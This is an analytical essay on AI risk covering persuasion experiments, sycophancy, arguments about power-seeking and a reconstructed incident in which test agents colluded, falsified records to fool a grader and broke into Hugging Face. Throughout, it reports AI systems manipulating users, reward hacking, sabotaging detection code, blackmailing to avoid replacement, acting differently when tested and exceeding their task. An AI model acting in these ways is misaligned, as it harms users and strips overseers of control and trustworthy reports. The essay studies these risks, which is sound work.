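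An AI system might also manipulate people to pursue its own aims, for reasons the next section explains. For example, it could persuade its auditors that it is safe. There is little direct evidence about this because in most persuasion experiments, researchers tell the model what to argue for.

### What makes AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. A conversation lasted nine minutes on average.

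GPT-4o was 41% and GPT-4.5 52% more persuasive in a chat than through a 200-word message. Tailoring messages to the individual, which people had worried about most, added less than half a point on the 100-point scale. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

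The researchers also tried eight strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners draw people out about their own experiences.

Developers without a rich company's resources can build persuasive AI too. Researchers used over 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At each turn, a small open model that can run on a laptop wrote at least a dozen candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

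The claims the models used to persuade people were not always accurate. Automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by almost 16 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were wrong.

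The number of claims made the models persuasive, and the falsehoods don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more convincing. A model that has to produce dozens of claims in a few minutes presumably runs short of true ones. Perhaps nobody meant to deceive the participants, but a person who hears 22 claims in a row, six or seven of them false, can't weigh the evidence very well.

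### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 participants who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

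| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, plus about 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 points |
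| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool showing what the AI would have said | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 points |

All the human groups could win prizes, which went up to £1,000 for every group except the random members of the public. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was measurably more persuasive than the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

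The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. As in the earlier study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

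The AI may have won mainly because it wrote faster than the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text as a real campaign would. Speed is still a real advantage in written conversation. The AI's rapid messages may also have left people less time to think of objections, which is closer to exploiting their judgement than to informing it.

In the last experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The experiment measured actual donations, though people may be more careful with a monthly direct debit than with a pound they have just been given.

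### Whether manipulative tactics work

These studies measured persuasion of every kind. Akbulut and colleagues tried to isolate manipulation in an experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group read one-sided information cards. A second and a third group talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky fund. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics with the second group and not to deceive the third.

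The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. An AI judge found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. This suggests that a goal can be enough to produce some manipulation without anyone asking for it, which is relevant to AI systems with aims of their own.

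The tactics brought little benefit. In the policy and finance tasks, both models changed more beliefs than the cards did, but the manipulative model did no better than the other on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The AI was least effective on health, possibly because its safety training made it repetitive and dull there.

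In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States. This is a reason for caution about the two political studies, which used British issues and online volunteers.

### Training on approval

Even if manipulation adds little on average, it might work well on a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well towards everyone else.

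A simple example shows why training would favour manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. An honest reply gets 70% approval from vulnerable users and from everyone else, while a manipulative reply gets 90% from vulnerable users and 20% from everyone else. A model that is honest with everyone then gets 70% approval overall, one that manipulates everyone gets about 21%, and one that manipulates only vulnerable users gets 70.4%. Training pushes the model towards this last behaviour because the reward is slightly higher. The company sees almost no change in average approval, and a tester who isn't vulnerable sees nothing wrong.

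A related problem appeared in a real product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. "Sycophancy" is the usual term for a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company first explained, in a statement quoted by Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training reward.

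The model flattered nearly everybody, so this wasn't targeted manipulation, which is probably why people noticed so quickly. A model that flattered only lonely or deluded people would have been much harder to catch.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for subtler harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, from Anthropic and two outside research groups, had Claude rate each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations among them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with under 1% of those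 about software.

Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing too readily. In the worst cases, it told people who thought they were being followed that this was "CONFIRMED", or accepted that a user was a prophet. In other cases, it wrote whole romantic conversations for people to copy out, and some later regretted it and said the messages weren't really theirs. These users often asked for exactly what they got, so "manipulation" may be too strong a word for much of this.

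Most of the ratings concern what could have happened. About one conversation in 2,000 showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. The true rate may be higher, because people don't always tell a chatbot afterward that it misled them.

Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. The simulated users of 2024 rewarded manipulation because researchers had designed some of them to be vulnerable to it, but real people now appear to reward some replies that are bad for them too. The share of conversations with this potential for harm grew in ratings that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect changes in who was giving feedback.

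### Reasons to doubt large effects

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser no longer gave detectably different amounts to charity. The earlier experiments had found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the decline probably happens within the first few weeks. Still, it is surprising that a single 14-minute chat about politics had a detectable effect after most of a year.

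The participants were also paid to have that chat. Outside a study, someone who disagrees with a chatbot about immigration can close the window, and most people would rather not read 37 claims about it. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might be much more persuasive than either a debater or an AI.

The number of people a campaign reaches may therefore matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign gets 50,000 of a million voters to talk to its chatbot, and 2% of those switch sides. That moves 1,000 votes and changes the margin by 0.2 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. The other side can use a chatbot too, and the effects may largely cancel out.

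These are good reasons to doubt that a single campaign could use AI to take over public opinion, but they apply less well to the companies that make the chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to these products every week, sometimes about politics, and return without being paid. A company could also decide which positions its models will argue for, which would give it influence even if every campaign had equal access. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. A later section discusses what such influence could do to collective self-government.

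### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list and said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as banning customers from using its models for political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold that September for models that could cause severe harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Its experiments on Gemini 3 Pro were part of this effort.

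Anthropic set no such threshold in its 2024 framework, saying that persuasion was not yet well enough understood to include. It relies more on the written principles it uses to train Claude. Under these, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This disclosure test is close to the idea of manipulation as hidden influence.

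These companies have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess. So OpenAI has to assess this risk in Europe even though its own framework left it out.

Google's approach seems the strongest against people who want to manipulate others with AI, because a threshold can delay a release, while a usage rule works only if somebody catches the customer breaking it. But a test for severe harm would probably have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behaviour already had a whole section against sycophancy, but that OpenAI still trained and released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

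## AI systems whose objectives diverge from human ones

An AI system has a divergent objective when it competently pursues a goal its developers and users did not intend. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a mild example. The fear is that a much more capable system could pursue another unintended goal and people would be unable to stop it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares an AI system whose objectives diverge from human ones to an employee who steals from the company, not one who gives a bad presentation. A system has an objective in this sense if it keeps choosing actions that lead to the same result when its circumstances change, whether or not it is conscious.

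### Three ways to go wrong

Developers may state the goal badly. They can't write down everything they care about, so they reward something they can measure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects examples from simple systems. One agent lost reward for every unwatered tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's top, and it learned to stand the block on end.

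Sometimes the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so the goal of collecting keys led to much the same behaviour as the goal of opening chests, and worked about as well. In new levels with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests.

An AI system can also pursue the right goal by the wrong means. Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her a table at a full restaurant, and it breaks into the booking system and cancels somebody else's reservation. Under Carlsmith's definition, the problem must lie in the objective, so this case fits the definition only if the objective includes the limits she took for granted. It seems sensible to include them, since she would be unlikely to say that the agent had done what she asked.

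The remedy depends on the fault. Developers can reword a badly stated goal, but rewording would not have helped with the chests, where the agent needed more varied training. The restaurant agent would have to respect limits that nobody had mentioned.

### The classical argument

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His first example is a chess-playing robot, which he says will, without special precautions, resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Being turned off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it win more. He calls these tendencies "drives" because they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

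The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into two general claims, and Carlsmith later built a full argument on them. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Resources and continued existence are useful for most goals, so capable agents will tend to seek them.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended.
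4. A capable enough system that sought power against people's wishes could succeed.
5. So building such systems could cost people control of their future for good.

Carlsmith also assumes that people will build and use these systems, because they will be useful and the dangerous ones may look safe at first. Many systems could each take some power until people had little left, so his argument does not require a sudden jump in ability or a single machine that takes over the world.

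### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He argues that a system could have any amount of that skill and still want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. In reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it, Bostrom argues that a strong enough desire for something else could override what it had discovered.

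This is a claim about what is possible, as Bostrom acknowledges, not about what is likely. A surgeon could hate her patients, but medical schools don't pick surgeons at random. Gallow makes a similar point about AI in *Instrumental Divergence*. A system trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things a mind could want.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is the best-known critic of this argument. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that our urge to survive and compete comes from natural selection, which machines have not gone through. Their position partly overlaps with Bostrom's, because both sides hold that intelligence does not bring any particular desire with it.

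But a machine that doesn't value power for its own sake might still seek it as a means to another goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then fetch the coffee. LeCun answered that engineers would build limits into the robot's objective and add more when they saw it misbehave. That leaves open whether ordinary goals lead to power-seeking and whether training can instil the limits.

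### Do most goals lead to power?

Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Keeping one's present goals helps because a system whose goal is to count sand will count less of it if someone changes that goal.

Carlsmith gives an early example. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying hidden and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them, although OpenAI had not rewarded them for controlling objects. Carlsmith admits that the simulated world was very simple and that it is unclear how much the players were planning.

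Thorstad's main criticism is that the second premise conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and, much more strongly, that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, and he finds that most of its defenders have argued for weaker ones.

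Gallow examines the step from the first claim to the second. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown and so must be treated as random, and asks which options it would choose more often than chance. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. An agent that only wants to bring someone milk from the shop as soon as possible would be foolish to make itself more intelligent first.

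Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question one of the tendencies that Gallow accepts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without trying to preserve its goals.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the premise on a mathematical footing in 2021. They define an agent's power in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

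Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, *V*\*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent could collect from there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over the rewards the agent might turn out to have. Power in this sense is how well the agent could expect to do from its current state, whatever it ends up valuing. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options usually give more power, and that for most possible rewards the agent does best by keeping its options open, which shutdown would prevent.

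As a rough illustration, suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and reach one of 99 other outcomes, and each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. There is then a 99% chance that its best option is to keep running.

Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland. If designers add a sealed-off area with 900 harmless outcomes, such as different ways of counting sheep, the same counting argument implies that the agent will go there 90% of the time. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If the agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting outcomes as much the same, then counting outcomes is not a way to predict its behaviour, including whether it will resist shutdown. He also points out that training doesn't assign values at random.

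These criticisms seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast, but they do less to weaken Carlsmith's argument, because he treats the link between goals and power as an empirical claim with exceptions. He describes a system that wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms but never tries to gain control of anything. He also expects training to remove any power-seeking that people can see. He worries about capable planners that understand the world well. To stay safe, such a system would have to keep rejecting plans for gaining power that it could tell would work.

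Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the premise but doubts that it is much use for prediction, since we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know the agent's goals. He thinks it is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the premise matters little for a system that answers customers' emails and more for one like Amodei's country of geniuses.

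### Does training instil the intended goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the most pessimistic view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't know what a model will want, because they grow it by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food but produced people who buy sweeteners with no energy in them. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise want strange things that only loosely resemble its training goals, and would have no reason to keep us alive. They think we would get only one attempt, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2023 that everyone dying is the "obvious thing that would happen".

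The comparison with evolution fairly shows how far a result can drift from the process that selected it. But developers, unlike evolution, test a model many times before release and can retrain it if they dislike the results, although this helps only with faults they can find.

Thorstad thinks the examples of badly learned goals come from systems too simple to provide much evidence about superintelligence, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its trials, as an AI does in a story Russell tells. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

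This shows that GPT-4o could identify the right answer, and a system that can identify what we want is easier to steer. It's weaker evidence about what the model would do, because a chatbot can describe good behaviour in conversation and behave differently when it has tools, a long task and a target score.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says it is absurd to think that AI systems will simply do as they are told, because companies have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in tests. But he also rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. He says people who make this claim mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find instead that models pick up many humanlike characters, or personas, from the text they learn from,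 and that later training mostly selects among these.

He is still worried, for a reason that needs fewer assumptions. AI models develop many odd behaviours. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will also be destructive, while the models are becoming more capable. He argues that the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is enough to create danger, without assuming any particular way things go wrong. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction. It might conclude that humans deserve to die for eating animals, or that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating the other players. He compares this with the fraction of people who were taught not to hurt others but still cause severe harm, because of how their brains work, how they were mistreated or the bad surroundings they lived in.

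Amodei's version seems easier to defend than Yudkowsky and Soares's because it doesn't depend on knowing what a superintelligence would want. It is also harder to test, because almost any strange behaviour fits it and it doesn't specify what fraction of models would be dangerous.

### Could people stop it?

Amodei argues that a hostile AI system could act in the physical world without a body, because it could take control of existing robots and vehicles, and because people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. Carlsmith adds that an agent might make copies of itself, mislead people about its goals or get them to depend on it.

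Writers on this subject often say that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans turned out, while people have a good deal of influence over AI.

LeCun expects well-behaved AI systems to keep the bad ones in check, as police do with criminals. Amodei doubts we can rely on this. AI companies use similar training methods, and many systems may be based on the same few models, so the same fault could appear in nearly all of them. Some technologies may also make attack easier than defence, so a few bad systems could do great damage even if most were good.

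### Evidence from the laboratory

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, an assistant gave a user code with security holes and didn't warn them. Afterwards the model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) mentions malicious advice and deception among the results.

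Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley's group also trained one model on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, and neither became misaligned. The second result is more informative because that model's training data also contained security holes. The misaligned model apparently learned from the context as well as the code, perhaps picking up what sort of character would secretly give a stranger faulty code.

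That would fit Amodei's account of personas, but the cause is still in dispute. *Follow the Gradient* describes another explanation, that being bad in general is a more stable solution than being bad only at code, and easier for training to find. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend too much on subjective ways of manipulating a model's internals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies from question to question. They could predict much of this variation from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, so the surprise may partly reflect how little we knew about the original model.

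*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears in models of many sizes from different developers. But the scores shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and the usual method can't distinguish a model that has turned malicious from one that has become generally worse at answering.

Betley's examples were deliberately bad, and no company sets out to train its model on sabotage. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic therefore tested whether ordinary training could produce something similar. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program report that it has passed its tests. They gave a model documents describing such cheats, then trained it on programming tasks from Claude's training in which the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and other bad behaviour appeared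 at the same time. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Amodei thinks the model "decided" it must be a bad person because it had cheated after being told not to. To fix this, the researchers told the model that cheating was allowed and would help them understand the training tasks. It kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, which fits Amodei's interpretation.

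In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. Each model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

Critics call such tests contrived, and this one plainly was, because the researchers supplied the threat and the secret and left the model very few other ways to save itself. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that look obvious only afterwards, and he cites the cheating experiment, which used real training tasks. He is partly right, but the researchers in that experiment had first taught the model about the cheats. Experiments like these can show that a kind of misbehaviour is possible, but a 96% rate in a contrived scenario is very weak evidence of how often it happens in an office.

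Artificial tests can also make models look better than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it treated the situation as real, the model behaved worse. In the blackmail study, Claude attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

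### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that was not designed to measure misalignment. The test used tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

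In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct an incident in which about 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check how they had got the answer, so they organised large projects to deceive the grader. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

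They were wrong about OpenAI's grader, which did not check their method, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

By 13 July, Hugging Face had locked out the agents that were still running. Most of the others had stopped the day before, probably because something outside the test shut them down. A later section discusses the pauses that followed at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day as the independent one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

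OpenAI gave the investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, more than a thousand complete transcripts. These were an unusually good source because they included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. An AI system sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
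|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and did not have time to check this sorting closely. The text a model writes before it acts may also not fully explain why it acts.

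Many agents wrote that the attack was clearly outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found one that refused to take part for this reason. Another asked the group whether to email a researcher to get access to his data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack, and it carried on. The investigators found that a handful of agents considered alerting a human, but they found no agent that did so.

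This weakens the hope that moral understanding will keep AI systems from behaving badly. Thorstad's GPT-4o gave the right answer to a hypothetical question, but the agents in July often reached the right answer in a real situation and then acted against it.

### Strange goals or too much zeal?

A reader of Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description. Perhaps the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the grader turned out to help them do so.

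Much of the evidence fits this. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, so the problem was their choice of target. Some of them ran on an unreleased model that the investigators describe as highly persistent. Nearly all of those in the table were trying to find out how to pass. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' own actions, but these were small trials aimed at the automated grader. If the agents had been plotting against their makers, one would expect them to try to hide from people, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of this.

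But zeal for the task doesn't explain why agents kept going after concluding that it was impossible. An overeager employee would tell his boss that the instructions made no sense. These agents tried to get a passing grade for work they knew they hadn't done, which resembles the behavior of the agent with the keys. Years of training on automatically graded tasks may have taught the models to pursue high scores, which they could usually get by doing the work but in this case could not.

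The help they gave one another is harder to explain. Agents passed on discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early. One wrote that it would not see the result but that helping was altruistic. Other agents had recruited some of these volunteers, at times under heavy pressure, but helping each other wasn't part of the task, and the volunteers risked whatever chance they had of passing. They may have been imitating human teamwork, which is common in the text that models learn from, or some earlier training may have rewarded cooperation. Outsiders can only guess at the cause without an investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforce this kind of misbehaviour.

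The attack also bears on the classical argument, since two-thirds of the agents in the table wanted shared resources or login details, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted of agents with a difficult goal. Bostrom had also allowed for the volunteers who gave up their runs, though they look like a counterexample to self-preservation. He wrote in 2012 that software agents able to copy themselves might care little about any particular copy as long as their goals survived. In Thorstad's terms, this is good evidence that agents will pursue power, but there was no sign that they wanted it on a scale that would disempower humanity.

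Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. She writes that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that it could draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the development of its successors. This is her personal view, and nobody has a scale for measuring "halfway". But she argues persuasively that the agents, though they made little effort to hide from people, were practising methods of falsifying records that would also have worked on people.

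The distinction between strange goals and excessive zeal matters less for safety than for deciding what to change. Russell's cancer-curing machine is dangerous through zeal alone, and the intruders' interest in a test score did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face. If impossible tasks caused the agents' behaviour, developers can check their tasks and reward agents for reporting that they are stuck. If training has taught models to chase scores, developers will have to change how they grade. Anthropic's method of giving a model permission to cheat would probably not have been enough, because it keeps cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour but does not stop the cheating itself, which caused the damage in July.

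## When a fear is existential

The attack on Hugging Face did real damage, but the company locked the agents out within days and carried on. People likewise notice most harms and repair what they can. A fear is existential if it concerns a harm that nobody could ever repair, so permanence matters as much as severity.

### What makes a harm existential

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth's intelligent life too early, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. The risk must be "crushing", meaning that it kills people or leaves them permanently much worse off, and it must affect nearly all future generations. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but was not existential, because the survivors rebuilt.

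The main idea in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) is lock-in, in which humanity loses its potential by getting stuck with a bad set of futures. That could mean extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

Bostrom explains why permanence matters with a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could have descendants for another billion years. Bostrom puts the number of possible future lives on Earth at 10¹⁶ or more. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million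 people. This argument convinces only people who value lives that may never begin, but extinction would also kill the eight billion people alive now.

The definitions are less clear in unusual cases. Bostrom counts any intelligent life that started on Earth as "humanity", so if AI systems killed everyone and then built a wonderful civilisation, it might not count as an existential catastrophe. Another difficult case is a society whose people are comfortable but have no power. They could conceivably take back control one day, so their potential is not quite gone, but their prospects are much worse. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. The loss of power in this society could count as an existential catastrophe under the second definition but not the first.

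### Jobs, manipulation and divergent objectives

Mass unemployment is existential only if people who are no longer useful to the economy also permanently lose the power to make anyone change course. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and was below 5% by 1942, once the country was at war. Millions suffered in between, but they could still vote, strike and change the government.

The fear of manipulation also needs an extra premise to be existential. Tobacco companies misled the public about cancer for decades, yet the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to about 11%, because scientists could publish their findings, journalists could report them, and courts and legislatures could act on them. The extra premise is that manipulation permanently disables all of these ways of correcting mistakes.

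That could happen if a handful of AI systems wrote most of the news, advised the regulators and summarised the evidence for voters. Their errors would turn up everywhere, and people would have few independent sources to check them against. Elections might continue, but voters can only punish a failed policy if they find out it failed. The persuasion experiments don't show anything close to this, since most of the effect of a single conversation faded within months.

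A takeover by an AI system with divergent objectives would meet both definitions directly, because the system could also stop people from taking back control. The dispute is about whether a takeover is likely.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could gradually take away human influence, even if every AI system does what its users ask.

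Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer them on purpose by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. They think it may matter even more that firms and governments can't function without people. A company has to attract staff and customers. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and officials, and has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Income and payroll taxes supply more than 80% of American federal revenue. Even a dictator can't rule if he alienates everyone who carries out his orders.

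AI would weaken this dependence. Firms that insisted on human staff and human decisions would lose business to firms that used AI instead. Governments would feel similar pressure from rival countries. As machines did more of the work, wages would make up less of national income, so people would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to cater to them. The government would collect its revenue from AI companies, and could automate its offices and eventually its police. It would then gain little from educating citizens or listening to them.

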